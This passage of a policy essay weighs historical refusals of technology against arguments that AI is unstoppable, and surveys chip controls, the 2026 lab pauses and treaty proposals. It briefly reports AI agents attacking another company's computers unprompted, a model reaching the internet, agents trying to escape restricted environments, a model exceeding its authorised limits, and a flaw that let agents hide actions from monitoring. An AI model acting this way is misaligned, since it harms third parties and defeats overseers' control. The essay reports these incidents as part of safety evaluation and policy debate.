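Restrictions on using nuclear power also slowed its development. Korzekwa writes that until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a constant fraction. Once companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high costs discouraged new customers.

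These countries' refusals of nuclear power count against the claim that a technology's timing and outcome are fixed. France and Italy share a border and had access to much the same technology, yet they made opposite choices that have lasted for decades. The refusals don't show that people could have prevented nuclear power altogether, because it already existed when these countries turned against it.

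### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Matthijs Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) lists "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" as an example of restraint. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were using them by the thousand. In Perrin's account, the Tokugawa rulers, who took power in the early 1600s, restricted gunmaking to a few licensed workshops. He writes that the samurai went back to the sword, partly because they disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained warrior from a distance.

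Historians have found that Japan never gave up its guns. David Howell shows in "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) that villagers owned many guns and used them to drive animals away from crops. Regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and schools taught gunnery. The rulers controlled who could own a gun and for what purpose, but they did not ban guns.

Japanese gun designs hardly changed for about two centuries, more because of peace than disdain for guns. Japan fought no major war between the rebellion of 1637–38, in which both sides used guns, and the arrival of American warships in 1853, so nobody had much reason to pay for better ones. Once the country faced foreign enemies, it quickly bought and made modern weapons.

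The Japanese case is evidence only against the claim that technology advances on a fixed schedule, because it shows that a technology can stagnate for two centuries where nobody needs to improve it. It favours the accelerationists on whether a technology can be prevented, since the delay ended when stronger rivals appeared.

| Case | How long people held back | Who broke ranks | What it counts against |
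|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | About seven months | Nobody known | Fixed timing, slightly; fixed outcome, slightly |
| Human cloning | More than 29 years so far | Nobody proven | Unpreventable, for a generation |
| Heritable gene editing | About six years until the first births | He Jiankui | Fixed outcome: no routine use so far |
| Biological weapons | Since 1969 in the United States | Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa | Fixed outcome |
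| Nuclear power | Decades in some countries | France and others never held back | Fixed timing; fixed outcome |
| Japanese firearms | About two centuries without much improvement | Not applicable: no general ban | Fixed timing |

### What a few chosen cases can prove

A single clear refusal of a useful technology would disprove the claim that people always build what is useful. Cloning comes closest to such a case, if it is useful. But we can't tell from these cases how often refusals succeed, because nobody has counted the technologies that people were tempted to build. Twenty successful refusals would be impressive out of forty tempting technologies, but trivial out of two thousand. The six cases in the table are also famous, and all but the Japanese one come from roughly the past sixty years, when governments have been unusually willing to regulate science.

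Maas thinks that such lists are probably too short. People forget weapons that were never built, such as the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. In a comment about his research, Maas describes a longer list of candidates on which he rates the strength of each restraint, though he calls the ratings subjective.

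A list of abandoned technologies can also overstate how often people refused them, because some lost to something better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Petrol cars could also travel much further without stopping, which would have been a good reason to buy one regardless of image.

A fairer test would start with all the technologies that experts considered feasible and valuable at some date, say 1970, and check which ones people later built. That would count successes and refusals by the same rule.

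### The reply that AI is different

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, have an answer to most of these cases. They argue that a society can easily give up nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams also make electricity. In their view, the real test is a technology that has no substitute and offers a quick, overwhelming advantage, and their main example is nuclear weapons. They add that Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to stop the smuggling of its industrial machinery abroad, and the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s.

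They accept that human cloning is a counterexample but think it tells us little, because it is too recent and its benefits would be too slow to arrive. A country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up. A simple calculation supports them on how recent it is. If there were a 2% chance each year that somebody would clone a baby, the chance of getting through 29 years without one would be about 56%, but the chance of getting through a century would be only 13%. If the yearly chance were 10%, we would very probably have seen a clone by now. The record so far is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance as high as 10%, but it is compatible with somebody cloning a baby within our grandchildren's lifetimes.

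The other cases fit the reply fairly well. Biologists went back to recombinant DNA within months. The United States could give up biological weapons more easily because it had nuclear ones. Some countries are reconsidering nuclear power now that they need more electricity. In 2025, Belgium repealed its plan to abandon it. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies hope to get an extra 5 to 50 gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, so that its owner could restart it.

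But the reply could become impossible to refute. Drago objects that whenever people refuse a technology, Barnett and his co-founders can say it must not have offered a decisive advantage. To avoid this, we have to judge the advantage by what people believed before they knew the result. The Soviet leadership considered biological weapons valuable enough to employ as many people on them as live in a small city, while Nixon's advisers thought the United States could do without them. Two rivals in the same arms race disagreed about whether the advantage existed, so it can't have forced both of them to act.

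Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since nobody doubts their power. According to Maas, governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Many of the countries that stopped had a powerful ally whose protection partly substituted for a bomb of their own. This record is strong evidence that a country can turn down even an overwhelming weapon. However, the countries that rely most on nuclear weapons have kept them, and the record doesn't show that the world could have avoided these weapons altogether.

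The effort to prevent nuclear weapons altogether failed early. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to preserve America's lead. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came only in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in preventing other countries from acquiring their own.

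In three of the failures that Barnett and his colleagues cite, governments were trying to stop the spread of technologies that already existed (the printing press, the British machines and the encryption software). AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to prevent its spread, because people who copy an invention already have a working design and know what it is good for. On that view, superintelligence would be easier to stop before anyone has built it. But today's AI already makes money, and engineers learn from it how to build the next system, so a government could not treat superintelligence as a separate invention that nobody has started on.

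Maas thinks AI lacks much of what made restraint possible in the past. Projects are easier to abandon when they will earn nothing for years, when one institution controls them, or when the public finds them repulsive. Korzekwa adds that companies can probably keep more of the profits from AI than from geoengineering, and that an inspector who can recognise a reactor under construction may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a new AI or updating a search engine.

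All this supports the claim that AI will be harder to refuse than cloning or nuclear power, but it doesn't follow that nobody can refuse it.

Past refusals could also partly fail and still be useful. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so a policy that stops nine out of ten achieves most of its aim. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a policy that stopped nine laboratories out of ten might only delay the danger. Grace would still value the delay. She complains that people who discuss AI tend to treat a temporary pause as if it were no pause at all.

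## Whether AI development can be slowed or steered

Very few companies can train a leading AI model, because training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that come from a short chain of suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It sells a few dozen a year, for around $200 million or more each. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, most of them to Nvidia's designs. A government with power over ASML or TSMC could therefore limit the supply of new AI chips, although it could not recall those already sold.

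The chips also need buildings and electricity. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, which is roughly the average power use of 750,000 American homes. A site of that size is easy to find on satellite images.

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander described in *Pause For Thought* how governments could use these bottlenecks to enforce a ban on training larger models. They would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part.

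The United States already restricts chip exports, though its aim is to stay ahead of China rather than to slow AI down. Controlling who buys chips doesn't stop people from renting them abroad, so on 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, anyone shipping such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States.

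The bottlenecks may not last, either. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine ASML makes, though it had not yet produced a working chip.

### Cheaper training, open models and rivalry

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. If the efficiency of AI software triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A limit on chips would have to get stricter every year to keep the same abilities out of reach. But the leading companies use the efficiency gains to train better models, so the most capable AI still comes from enormous data centres. Rules for large data centres can therefore restrain the leading companies for longer than they can keep any particular ability from everyone else.

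Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its leading open-weight model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. If the leaders stopped, their open-weight rivals might catch up within months. The rivals might then slow down too, since some of them learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs.

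Rivalry between states is harder to measure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the top American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In a policy paper, Anthropic argues that access to American computing power will decide whether Chinese companies catch up. If so, the United States could slow down a little without losing its lead by keeping its chips from China. But China would have little reason to sign an agreement that kept it in second place, and the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

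### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, they asked the US government to work with other countries to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI. The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's computers, although nobody had asked them to. Other companies reported milder incidents. By the end of November OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped or postponed part of their work twice.

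The length of task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, according to the latest estimate, and the last column of the table compares each pause with that doubling time. The comparison assumes that each pause stopped all progress, but none did.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | Share of one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks | Stronger controls after the July attack | About a ninth |
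| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability; riskier training exercises | Several weeks | Better security and alignment | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | About an eleventh |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no incident | About a third |

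OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company ended the September pause on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws the agents found. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

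OpenAI also withheld from the public a model that it had already trained and still has. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Amodei made the fullest case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as the one in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can teach them much more, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly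 reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and promised to match Amodei's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

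AI companies kept releasing new models. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic released two models in November. Anthropic defended the releases by saying it meant to moderate the pace, not to stop.

At the end of that month, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer and is moving over 100 more employees. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits that they will make up for some of the lost time.

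### How much the pauses changed

If ability doubles every four months, a complete halt of two weeks leaves it about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, and one of six weeks leaves it about 21% lower. The real effects must have been smaller, because each company stopped only part of its work.

A pause at one company delays the best AI in the world only until the next company catches up. Suppose the leader is three weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six weeks. The rival will reach the next level of capability three weeks after the leader would have, so the pause delays that level by three weeks at most.

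The pauses are therefore evidence that companies can change the timing of AI, but so far only by days or weeks. They provide almost no evidence about whether people could prevent superintelligence, because both companies intended to resume and neither tried to stop permanently and failed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

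The pauses count against the simplest version of the argument from competition. If the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, we would expect OpenAI to have carried on. Its behaviour fits the version of the two-lab game in which a lab can ruin itself by rushing.

But the labs may also have had little to lose by slowing down. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* summarises an article in which the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that a slower pace suits the labs, since each new model costs more than the last and investors want to see a path to profit. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, and its shares rose that day. A company that holds back when it has little to lose might not do so if a rival were about to take its customers.

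### What governments have agreed to

AI companies may need government help to slow development together, because an agreement between competitors to do so could count as an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

President Trump has shown little interest in one. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and concerns oversight rather than speed. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that AI needed careful watching but that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates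 'AI For All'* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of an AI bill, though Trump could veto it.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the discussions a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military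 decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

None of this restricts what either country may build, but the talks give them a place to negotiate restrictions if they ever want to. IFP recommends using the talks to prepare ways for each country to check the other's compliance.

### Proposals for a lasting limit

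Amodei wants Congress to pass a "speed limit". After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that regulators could block the training of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

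Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. In his view, the driver should stop.

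Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. However, people and older models could keep working during the waits.

OpenAI has proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested on 30 November that the limit should rise in steps as safety methods improve, with companies first showing that people can see and understand what a model is doing. UA.News reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than sacrifice human control to build it. OpenAI has not said what role governments should play or what should happen to a company that broke the limit.

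In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio were among the first to sign. The ban could be permanent if scientists never agreed. The statement contains no plan for enforcing the ban.

The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to put them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s running at a typical 40% of their top speed would take about five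 years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so anyone secretly breaking the limit would need many more chips to do it quickly.

Better algorithms would make a fixed limit on training computation less effective. If efficiency triples each year, then in just under three years 10²⁴ calculations would be enough to train a model as good as GPT-4. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods.

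### Whether states would cheat

Verdon's first objection to a pause is that America and China would secretly break it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a precedent that supports him. But a data centre on the scale of Colossus 2 is much harder to disguise than an anthrax laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. Inspectors could also compare the number of chips that factories have made with the number that owners have declared. Small projects would be much harder to detect. A secret site with a hundredth of Colossus 2's power would use about nine megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres.

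With software efficiency tripling each year and the same kind of chips, a project that small would need a little over four years to match what the large data centre could do at the start. It might take longer, because an isolated team would have fewer people looking for better algorithms. So even if governments missed some cheating, a treaty could delay superintelligence by several years. This counters the claim that a pause would be useless, but not the claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive.

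A country could also prepare in private during a pause and then openly break the agreement. If China spent a ten-year pause building chip factories and then left, it might start the new race level with the United States. To prevent this, a treaty would have to cover chip production and give inspectors access to the factories.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. An army would have more secrets than a company does. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators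 had not checked the fixes.

Amodei objects to a pause largely because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, which is a reason not to pause alone. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered. Amodei might still refuse, because he also cites the benefits of AI and is confident that people can build it safely, but the dispute would then be about whether a pause is desirable rather than whether it is possible.

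### Whether enforcement would need tyranny

Verdon's second objection is that a government could enforce a ban only by controlling every computer and monitoring people's homes. He would rather see many people own powerful AI. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) calls this a "Second Amendment for AI", after the US constitutional right to bear arms.

Others share this fear. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a global pause is unlikely, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would bring too great a risk of permanent global tyranny. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objected to Amodei's second essay because it discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy, but not how to ensure that the officials who would have the power to switch it off are trustworthy.

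Supporters of a ban reply that it does not have to cover every computer. Nobody in 2026 can train a leading model in a basement, so inspectors could begin with a few hundred large sites and would not need to check laptops. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants in dozens of countries since the Cold War without those countries giving up self-government.

This reply gets weaker with time. If efficiency kept tripling every year, after about two and a half years one chip could do work that takes sixteen today. The authorities would then have to monitor much smaller computers or prevent people from discovering better algorithms. Funders and journals could discourage most of that research, but stopping a determined programmer from working on it at home would take something closer to what Verdon describes. His objection is therefore much stronger against a fifty-year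 ban than against a five-year pause.

Verdon believes that concentrated AI power ends in tyranny. He therefore has to compare the danger of giving inspectors power over AI with the danger of an unrestricted race, since a company or state that won the race could have more of that power than any inspector.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary pause might never end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government took its oldest reactors offline for what was meant to be three months, and the shutdown became part of a plan to close every reactor. Governments could also regulate AI so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban. Two years later, Barnett and his co-founders wrote that barriers to full automation would only delay the inevitable. These views are consistent if an indefinite pause would eventually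 collapse, but for people alive today, a fifty-year delay might have the same effect as prevention.

### Choosing the direction

Someone who thinks superintelligence is certain to come can still try to influence what comes before it. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development. He recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. This is consistent with his technological completion conjecture, because even if people eventually obtain every important capability, they might be much safer if they obtain some before others.

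Suppose that in five years anyone with a small laboratory will be able to design a deadly virus, and nobody can change that date. If a vaccine that works against whole families of viruses is eight years away, the world will be exposed for three years. Extra money that brings the vaccine forward to year four would prevent that exposure without delaying the dangerous technology.

In his essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), Vitalik Buterin called the idea "d/acc", a name that echoes e/acc. The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He agrees with e/acc that technology has done enormous good and that slowing all of it down would be a mistake. But he denies that markets will choose the best direction on their own, since people often pay too little for protection that mostly benefits their neighbours. His examples of such protection include better air filters,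 early detection of epidemics, software that can be proved free of certain errors, and tools that help people judge what is true online. Like Verdon, he prefers technologies that people can use without putting anyone in charge.

In a January 2025 sequel, Buterin suggested preparing a way to slow AI by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would keep working only if three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would apply to all such chips or none, which would prevent exemptions for favoured users. Better algorithms would take about four years to make up for a 99% cut, longer than the pause itself. The design answers part of Verdon's worry because it controls industrial hardware without requiring surveillance of individuals. But whoever controlled the three bodies would still have great power.

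Barnett and his co-founders would say the order of inventions is largely fixed. They may be right about small steps that depend on one another, but a tool for detecting viruses and a tool for designing them are separate projects, and governments already decide how much to spend on each.

A more serious difficulty is that the same research can help both sides. OpenAI and other labs began training AI on people's ratings of its answers partly to make it safer, but the technique then helped make ChatGPT popular enough to set off a race. The ability to find mistakes in software is likewise as useful to attackers as to defenders. While testing its defences in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI discovered that attackers could exploit a mistake in Brotli, a program that much of the web uses to compress data. Because OpenAI reported it, Brotli's developers could release a safe version. Someone had corrected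 the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but no new version had come out, so for months the correction protected almost nobody.
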